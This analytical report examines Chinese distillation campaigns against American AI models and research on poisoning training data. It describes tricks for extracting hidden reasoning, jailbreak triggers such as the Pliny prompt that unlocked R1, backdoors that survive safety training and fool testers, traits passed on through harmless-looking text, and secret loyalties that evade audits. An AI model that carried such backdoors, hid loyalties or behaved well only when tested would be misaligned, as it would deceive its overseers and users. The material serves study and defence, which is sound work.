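loss = −Σ ln q(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This is ordinary fine-tuning with the teacher in place of a human writer. An outsider who asked the question thousands of times would get "Sydney" in about 8 per cent of the replies, and the average loss would again be 0.74. Repeated sampling therefore reveals the same information as the probabilities, but much more slowly, and most collectors would rather spend their money on new questions. One practical advantage of text is that any model can train on it, whereas matching probabilities is awkward unless both models split text into the same tokens.

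### From prompts to a trained student

A small academic project shows the basic steps. The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on these examples.

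Selecting the best answers can make the training data better than the teacher's average answer. If the teacher solves a maths problem only 30 per cent of the time, a collector who asks eight times has a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one correct solution. He can check the final answers, discard the wrong solutions and train the student on the rest. For programming tasks, he can check the answers by running the code.

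The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning, so many American developers hide it. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer. Another Chinese developer, which Anthropic doesn't name in this instance, sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the developer then used the tricks that worked on a larger scale.

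The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, by writing tasks for the student or grading its attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that a simple sum can be checked without a capable grader, but judging whether a program still works after being rewritten in another language requires one. Because the student learns from its own attempts and isn't limited to imitating the teacher, it could in principle overtake the teacher on tasks that are easier to grade than to do.

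Studies have reached different conclusions about how much a student model gains. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and found that they copied its style well enough to impress human raters, but hardly improved on tasks that the collected answers didn't cover. In 2025 DeepSeek reported a much better result after fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on examples from its own R1 model. The student solved about 73 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent for the same Qwen model trained directly with reinforcement learning. The later experiment had a stronger student and full reasoning to copy, which probably explains most of the difference between the two studies.

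Distillation doesn't transfer the weights, the training code or the record of failed experiments. The copier also needs a decent pretrained model and the chips to train it, and the resulting student model learns little about skills the questions didn't cover. Safety training tends not to transfer either. Anthropic reported in September that its own research found a distilled student can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected answers barely mention those subjects, because better general reasoning helps across subjects.

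### The accusations

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it told members of the House select committee on China that it had evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek employees of developing ways around its access restrictions. Also in February, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini model, but did not say who was responsible.

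Anthropic gave the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report covered seven developers and much larger numbers.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
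|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count; allegedly bought other people's exchanges |

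Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June, alleging 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September allegations, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Internazionale. Moonshot denies that distillation explains its Kimi K3 model's performance and credits its own changes to the model's design.

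Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, information attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other firms that saw the same activity. It traced the February DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic hasn't published the logs. Anthropic also competes with these companies and used the February post to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported.

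On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed the White House memorandum NSTM-4, which added official backing but little evidence. In it, he alleged that foreign entities were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. The memo names no company. According to Security Management, he promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate and work with them on best practices.

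On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies inferred distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

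### What "awareness" means

The agencies say that the six companies acted "Likely with Chinese government awareness", so at most they accuse the government of tolerating the campaigns. They write "knowledge" instead of "awareness" in their section on attribution, but they don't say that the government ordered the campaigns, paid for them or chose what to extract.

Some evidence suggests that the Chinese government does more than tolerate distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and concluded that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*. But encouraging distillation doesn't show that the government told anyone to open accounts with stolen credit cards.

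CNAS suggests that the campaigns may have been coordinated, because different companies used similar methods. Shared suppliers would explain the similarity just as well. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts that Alibaba was using, and concluded that many organisations used the same resellers. CNAS also cites a House committee finding that some resellers' traffic crosses the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom. These state-owned carriers handle a large part of Chinese internet traffic, so the finding shows that the state had an opportunity to watch the campaigns but is little evidence that it decided to support them.

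One of Anthropic's findings counts against close state control. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers included a user probably linked to the Chinese military, who uploaded surveillance footage of one person's movements around Chengdu, and engineers building a system for a police bureau. An intelligence service running the operation would surely have stopped the two companies from sending that material to an American company.

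### Dates that do not fit

The advisory says DeepSeek collected answers from twelve American models between "late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. This timeline is mistaken, because DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models were available.

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | Earliest DeepSeek version that could plausibly have used it |
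|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update of March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 previews | Spring 2025 | R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Late May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1 at a stretch, or its September update |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

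The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names OpenAI never used. The agencies may have meant the small versions of GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025.

DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 for updated versions, so the agencies may have meant all the versions with those names. That would explain most of the list but not the dates, because DeepSeek could not have collected answers from Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. The agencies may have described an earlier campaign but attached a list covering a longer period.

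The mistake matters because the original R1 did much to change Western opinion of Chinese AI. The list supports a claim that the original R1 could have learned from OpenAI's models, but not that it learned from Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 or Grok 4.

Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so distilling it may not have broken any rules.

### What sixteen million exchanges cost

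If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February contained 1,500 tokens, the total was 24 billion tokens. At $25 per million tokens, a typical list price for a top model's output, they would have cost $600,000. Mahmood estimated the cost of a single large training run at $400 million.

The exchanges may have been much longer. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, that they contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens in total. That is roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for programming tasks in which the model reads a lot of code. At $25 per million tokens, the exchanges would cost between $3.75 million and $10 million. The true cost would be lower, since developers charge less for the text a model reads than for the text it writes, and resellers offer discounts.

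CNAS compares the total with the data that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. It says that even a third of the extracted tokens would be larger "by orders of magnitude", but a third of Lambert's estimate is only 8 to 21 times as large. DeepSeek accounted for about 1 per cent of the exchanges and MiniMax for about 80 per cent. At Lambert's average length, DeepSeek's share comes to between 1.4 billion and 3.75 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 data.

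The price of the answers is a poor guide to their value, since ten thousand hard problems with clean solutions could be worth more than millions of routine chats. But the arithmetic shows that the price would hardly deter a large company, so a developer has to make the answers difficult to collect or less useful for training.

### How a developer notices

Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. No individual would use a model that constantly, but a customer-service program might, so the developer can use this pattern only to decide which accounts to investigate.

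Subscriptions give a clearer signal. At 1,500 tokens per exchange and $25 per million tokens, an account with 850 exchanges a day would use about $960 worth of output in a month. If the subscription cost a flat $200, somebody was probably sharing or reselling the account. The three agencies advise developers to compare usage with subscriptions and to watch for new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately.

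Accounts that look harmless individually may look suspicious when examined together. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Prompts can also match across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

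Chinese users often reach American models through resellers known as "transfer stations". These services open accounts in bulk, sometimes with false identities or stolen cards, and forward customers' requests through servers outside China. The market is well developed. CNAS found that the leading seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 transactions, and that one large service listed the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses. A transfer station hides the collector's name and location and mixes distillation requests with other customers' translation and homework requests, but it can't hide the prompts, because the model can only process them in readable form.

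Even so, a collector can divide a campaign among several clouds and developers so that no single company sees all of it. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' text with the developer. CNAS proposes that companies exchange hashes, short codes computed from the prompts, so that they can spot matches without showing each other the text. American firms hesitate because they don't know how competition law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of customers' messages, apply to such exchanges.

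The requests that Moonshot passed on from its own customers would also be hard to catch with volume alarms. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 in ten days from 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account. They came from real people with real questions, so in most respects they were ordinary use.

Outsiders can instead look for signs of copying in the student model. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, and in 2025 Sam Paech, an Australian developer, argued that the updated R1 favoured the same words as Gemini. Neither observation proves much, because a student can pick up these traits from ordinary web pages, which contain a lot of text written by American models.

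A watermark would be better evidence. The developer uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves and makes the model choose slightly more often from one half. A student model trained on the answers may inherit this preference. If chance would give 50 per cent favoured tokens, a sample of 10,000 tokens would contain 52 per cent or more only about once in 30,000 tries. Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta showed in 2024 that they could detect such traces with high confidence even when only 5 per cent of the student's training text carried the watermark. They needed access to the student's weights, which many Chinese developers publish for their models. The developer would still have to rule out that the student had picked up watermarked text from public websites.

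### Blocking requests and altering answers

Once a developer is confident it has found a campaign, it can ban the accounts or make their owners prove who they are. Anthropic does both, and says Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning rather than the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training.

These defences may be having some effect. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date partly because of safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The same article says that safeguards have slowed Moonshot too. Both companies were also worried about new American restrictions on overseas computing power, so it is unclear how much of the delay the safeguards caused. Safeguards on one model can also divert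 copying to others. Anthropic's September report says that when protections on its Fable model frustrated Zhipu's attempts to extract hacking skills, Zhipu's staff turned to an older Claude model and to a rival American developer's best model, because they thought both had weaker safeguards.

The agencies' more aggressive recommendation is to "Subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. A developer might leave out useful reasoning steps or put small mistakes in worked examples. Collectors would then pay for data that made their models worse, and would have to doubt everything they had collected before. Gus Weiss similarly proposed sending doctored goods to the KGB in 1982. But he had a list of Soviet orders to fill, whereas an AI developer has to guess which of its customers is the collector.

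Suppose that 1,000 of a developer's million business accounts belong to distillers, and that its detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other accounts. It would flag 900 distillers and nearly 5,000 innocent customers. If the developer blocked every flagged account, the innocent customers could complain and get their accounts back. If it instead secretly altered its answers to those accounts, a hospital's software supplier might build on faulty code for months without knowing it. Researchers who test models by sending thousands of similar prompts would be especially likely to be flagged, and they might publish results that don't apply to the model other customers use.

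Altered answers may harm the collectors less than these customers. According to the agencies, Chinese companies already use quality checks to detect such countermeasures. They can ask the same question from different accounts, compare the answers and discard the odd ones, but an ordinary customer has no reason to do this. A developer would do better to alter answers only for accounts that other evidence already links to a distiller, and to include no false statements even then. Withholding the reasoning from everyone, as Anthropic now does, at least treats all customers alike.

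### China's reply and the fairness argument

Chinese officials mostly defend distillation rather than deny that it happens, although the embassy called the White House memo slander. At talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July, officials said distillation was standard and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments, according to an American official quoted by The Straits Times. The Ministry of Commerce also defended it in September, calling it a neutral technique.

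They are right that distillation is standard practice. Anthropic itself says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones, OpenAI has sold tools that help customers do it, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to build its open Olmo 3 model. The ministry says American firms have distilled Chinese models, but if those models were open and their licences allowed distillation, the firms did nothing comparable to opening thousands of false accounts.

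Another objection is that American developers trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) framed the February dispute as a question of where theft ends and normal industry practice begins. Anthropic's complaint looks hypocritical because the company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. But that doesn't excuse stolen credit cards or the use of customers' private conversations without their knowledge.

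### Whether American law forbids it

Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. American developers' terms of service forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, but breaking a contract isn't a crime, and winning damages from a company in China would be difficult.

Copyright is unlikely to help a developer, because American law protects works by human authors and a model's answers generally don't have one. The developer would also struggle to claim the answers as trade secrets, because it sells them to anyone with an account, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets owners sue over stolen secrets, expressly allows reverse engineering. It would have a better case over the model's hidden reasoning, which it deliberately conceals and which the collector has to use deceptive prompts to extract.

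Using false identities and stolen cards is easier to prosecute. CNAS thinks it could amount to wire fraud, and perhaps to unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Those charges would fit the resellers better than a developer that bought access from them without asking questions. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), another Washington think tank, concludes that existing computer-fraud and trade-secret law probably can't deal with organised extraction on this scale. It also warns that a badly drafted new law could discourage legitimate research.

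### H.R. 8283 and sanctions

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) on 15 April 2026. According to a summary by FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, it would have the government assess extraction attacks on closed American models and publish a list of the attackers. It would also authorise sanctions against them, and the government could put them on the Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to the companies named.

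The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), published in May, estimated that the bill would require $35 million of spending by 2031. Policy Soup's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, still showed the bill at the committee stage in August, with no vote in either chamber.

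The administration has threatened to act without a new law. On 23 July Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" when covert distillation crosses into theft. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation on 17 November, it pointed to earlier statements by officials, including Bessent's.

Adding a company to the Entity List might not cut it off from American models. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military, but Anthropic was still counting requests from Zhipu in July 2026. CNAS notes that the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat API access to a model as subject to its export controls. The think tank therefore wants the president to declare a national emergency, which would let him forbid American companies to serve the developers he names.

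## Poisoning a model through its training data

A company that trains on collected answers has to trust that nobody altered them to mislead it. American developers take a similar risk with most of the text they use, because strangers wrote it. A foreign government could exploit this by putting text where a developer will probably pick it up, without stealing anything or breaking into a network.

### Five ways in

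The easiest way to poison a model is to publish poisoned text on the open web, which requires no access to the company. But the attacker can't control whether the text gets past the developer's filters, and can't find out whether it did until the model comes out months later. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, calls this a "spray and pray" operation.

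Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, a standard source of training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack in which Chinese operatives break into a developer's systems, study how it screens its training data, and then fill public code sites with text that will pass the screening. A developer therefore has reason to protect its filtering code as well as its model weights.

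Fine-tuning data is harder for an attacker to reach than web text. Developers pay outside firms to hire experts and freelancers, who write good answers and practice tasks. An attacker would need a job at one of these firms or a firm of their own. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably check this data less strictly than web text, because developers expect attacks to come from the web.

Developers also train models on ratings from users, who press a thumbs-up button, and from paid graders, who compare answers. Attackers with ordinary accounts could work together to reward slanted answers, though everyone else's ratings would compete with theirs. Ratings can strongly affect a model's behaviour. In April 2025, an OpenAI update that gave them more weight accidentally made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Paid graders have more influence over a model, but Javier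 Rando and Florian Tramèr found in 2023 that dishonest graders would need to corrupt about 5 per cent of the ratings for a backdoor to reach the finished model.

Developers increasingly train on text written by other models. To poison that text, an attacker would have to control the model that writes it, or publish a generated data set that developers want to use.

The best-placed attacker is an employee who prepares fine-tuning data, or a hacker with that employee's login. Either one can read the filters, write examples that pass them, and see whether the poison worked.

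| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | What could weaken the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | None | Filters, the rest of pretraining, then all later training |
| Purchased or contracted data | A job at a supplier, or a supplier of his own | Quality checks, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Human feedback | User accounts, or work as a grader | Honest ratings of the same behaviour |
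| Text from another model | Control of that model or of a published data set | Filters, and any training that follows |
| An insider's edit | An employee or a stolen login | Only the training that remains, which may be very little |

Later training can weaken the effect of poisoned data, and data that enters late generally has less training after it. The web is the easiest entry point, but web data enters early, so the developer has the most chances to undo the damage.

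### What 250 documents did

Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data. For a large model, even 0.1% would mean billions of tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

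The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted a model that wrote normally until the trigger phrase appeared and then produced nonsense. This behavior would annoy a user but do little other harm, and it is easy to measure before a model is fine-tuned.

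The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size tested, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

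The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. Mahmood gives the share for the largest, a 13-billion-weight model, as "less than 5% of data at that stage of training". This is true but misleading, because 5 per cent is about 30,000 times the real share. The figure may come from a smaller experiment in the same paper, in which poisoned examples made up between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the data. It makes poisoning sound much harder than it was, which weakens Mahmood's argument.

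He goes too far in the other direction when he writes that a few hundred samples could "likely" poison even the largest frontier models. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example would be 77 times the size of the largest one Souly and colleagues tested. The number of documents needed hardly changed between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and it may stay flat beyond that, but their results don't establish that it does.

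Their smaller experiments suggest that the finding also applies to backdoors that do something other than produce gibberish. They taught a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German at a trigger. In fine-tuning, they taught a version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. In both cases, success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data 100-fold made little difference.

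Reviewers can't realistically find so few poisoned documents by hand. If the documents in the 260-billion-token training set averaged 1,000 tokens each, there were about 260 million of them. A team that read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Automatic filters do better because they check every document. If a filter removed 99 per cent of the poisoned documents, the attacker would have to publish 25,000 to get 250 through.

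Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of simple behaviours, and they don't know whether a more complicated one, such as misusing a computer in a particular setting, would need more poisoned documents. They also did not put their pretrained models through realistic safety training, and they state that they did not demonstrate a successful attack from start to finish.

### What later training removes

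The best-known work on this question is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety methods of the time: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against it.

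The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that it behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the resulting impression of safety false and dangerous.

Mahmood uses this result to argue that backdoors are hard to remove. It supports his argument when the attacker is an insider, since Hubinger's team controlled the fine-tuning and trained the backdoor into the models directly. An attacker who plants web pages has no such control, and the backdoor would have to survive far more training.

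Later studies of web-style poisoning differ on how well a backdoor survives further training. Yiming Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that a gibberish backdoor planted in pretraining survived two kinds of fine-tuning, but their models had at most 7 billion weights and they poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data. Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor in their German-switching model slowly weakened as they kept training it on clean text. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few runs to explain why.

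Banerjee and Aarne also cite a test of 24 models in which larger models picked up harmful behaviour from a little poisoned data faster than smaller ones. So a backdoor is probably easier to plant in a larger model and more likely to persist there. But none of these experiments followed a backdoor from a web page through all the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a frontier developer does. An experiment that did would show how worried a developer should be about the open web.

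### Traits hidden in generated text

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through text that looks entirely harmless, which a filter for suspicious text could miss. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any lists that broke a strict format, then trained a second copy of the model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy answered "owl" more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before this training. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning.

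It worked only when both models came from the same starting model, or a very similar one. That would protect American developers from most foreign teacher models, since a Chinese company doesn't have the starting weights of a closed American model. But a 2026 attack called Phantom Transfer works between different models. Banerjee and Aarne report that the attack's inventors gave another model an exact description of the attack and the behaviour it produced, but the model still could not pick out the poisoned samples.

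Nobody has fully explained what carries the trait. In the discussion of *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one person suggested that a model's fondness for a political leader affects many of its small word choices, and that another model can learn the fondness from them. That person found the explanation unsatisfying because it gives a defender nothing specific to remove.

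Jan Betley and colleagues found another way round the filters. They trained a model on the goals of the friendly robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told the model the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the goals of that film's killer robot. The fine-tuning data contained neither the trigger nor the murderous behaviour, but the model could link the two using what it had already learned about the films.

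These attacks make it riskier for any developer to use training data from another developer's model. If China's Ministry of Commerce is right that American firms have distilled Chinese models, those firms' models may have picked up traits that their filters could not detect. A Chinese developer that collects millions of Claude's answers for training runs the same risk. The risk is hypothetical in both cases, since nobody has reported finding a trait that a developer deliberately passed to a rival in this way.

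### From a trigger to a secret loyalty

An attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor has to decide in advance what the model will do and when, whereas a model with a secret loyalty to the attacker could work out how to help without being given a specific plan.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from the British research organisation Forethought, uses "secret loyalties" for a range of behaviour. At the simple end, a model might do one fixed thing when it sees a code word. At the other end, it would constantly judge whether it had an opportunity to act for its patron and choose how to use it. Banerjee and Aarne use "sophisticated secret loyalties" only for that far end, where the model schemes without any trigger.

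The difference in definitions matters because researchers have built only the simpler kind. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights that researchers trained to favour a particular actor under a hidden condition. This evidence needs careful interpretation because the unaltered models also gave some loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts.

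Poisoning a model so that it schemes for an outsider is still conjecture. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that models at the time lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to do this, though they thought models might gain these abilities soon. In their view, the same poisoned data that would give a weak model a crude bias might teach a much more capable one to plan.

They also doubt that web text alone could do it, because a loyalty may require more precise changes than an outsider can make. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, another LessWrong post, guesses that instilling a loyalty might take much more poisoned data than a single trigger does. A frontier model already has information about the Chinese Communist Party and its aims, but an attacker would have to make the model pursue those aims across many situations. *ML research directions for preventing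 catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Forethought's note on the most dangerous forms of poisoning, warns that its author is less confident than usual in its conclusions.

Mahmood relies on Banerjee and Aarne, but they are more cautious than he is about cruder sabotage. They think a state is unlikely to spend much on making American models worse "at current AI capability levels", though that could change if AI became central to weapons. They consider states the most likely attackers overall, but think the risk of diplomatic consequences deters some governments.

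Mahmood reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, has named model poisoning among the concerns that have stalled the use of AI there. As with the doctored goods sent to the KGB, suspicion alone could help a rival if it led American officials to distrust a sound model.

### The text that unlocked R1

Mahmood and others cite the poisoning of DeepSeek's R1 to show that poisoning through training data happens outside the laboratory. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) is the first-hand account. Pliny is the pseudonym of a researcher known for jailbreaks, who had published a collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Marco Figueroa worked on a programme that pays people for finding weaknesses in AI systems.

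In January 2025, a user gave DeepSeek's R1 a short prompt that named Pliny and told the model to free itself as he had freed others. R1 dropped its restrictions, although it was not connected to the internet. Figueroa concluded that DeepSeek must have trained the model on Pliny's collection. He saw this as confirming a July 2024 prediction, made in an online discussion, that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models.

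Mahmood writes that a researcher "inserted a hidden backdoor trigger" by changing text that he guessed companies were training on. The account is less definite. It describes planting a trigger as something a researcher could do, and says that people found the effect by trying the prompt. It includes no confirmation from DeepSeek and no search of the training data, so its conclusions rest entirely on how the model behaved.

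That inference is plausible, since GitHub is a common source of training data, but R1 may simply have been easy to jailbreak. Cisco researchers reported the same month that it failed to block any of the 50 harmful prompts they tried. A model trained on ordinary posts about Pliny could also have complied with a request to imitate his work. Figueroa could have tested the inference by repeating the prompt with an invented name or by checking whether R1 could reproduce passages from the collection.

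Pliny used a similar method on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, and some observers called that poisoning too. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, he said he had seeded instructions on the internet months earlier and the model's search tool had picked them up. In that case the model read the text while answering and had not necessarily trained on it. A developer can stop the model from reading the text this way by blocking the page.

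### The Pravda network

The distinction between searching and training is also central to the argument over Russia's Pravda network, which is unrelated to the old Soviet newspaper's site. The network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, rather than to a government office. Moscow routinely denies running disinformation campaigns abroad.

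The sites publish roughly 10,000 articles a day, but few people read them. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the operators were probably writing for AI models, a practice it called "LLM grooming". In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

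Two months later, NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, published *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). It tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three kinds of prompt for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request meant to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 34 per cent of the 450 answers, debunked them in 48 per cent and gave no useful answer in the rest.

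*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result. The researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each in Manchester and in Bern.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

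The two studies differ mainly on how often chatbots repeated the network's claims, while their figures for how often chatbots linked to it are fairly close. One reason may be that a third of NewsGuard's prompts were written to elicit misinformation. The report doesn't break down its results by type of prompt, so those 150 prompts could in principle account for nearly all of the 151 false answers. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a note of caution. The academics complained that NewsGuard had published neither its full set of prompts nor its coding rules.

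Their own study is small. They collected all the answers on one day in April 2025, in English, and nearly all the links came from Copilot. The links appeared almost only in answers to narrow questions that few reputable outlets had covered, such as detailed stories about laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps "data voids" and think they explain the links better than grooming does. But someone who invents an obscure claim creates such a gap and can then fill it. Riddle, an online magazine about Russia, notes that propaganda works especially well where reliable information is scarce. The study shows that few users would come across this material, but it doesn't show whether the network's operators are trying to groom models.

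Neither study shows that a model learned anything from Pravda in training, because the chatbots could search the web. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 pages from the main English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of an archive that gains around two billion pages a month, but Souly and colleagues' work suggests that a small share can be enough to poison a model, at least with text built around a trigger.

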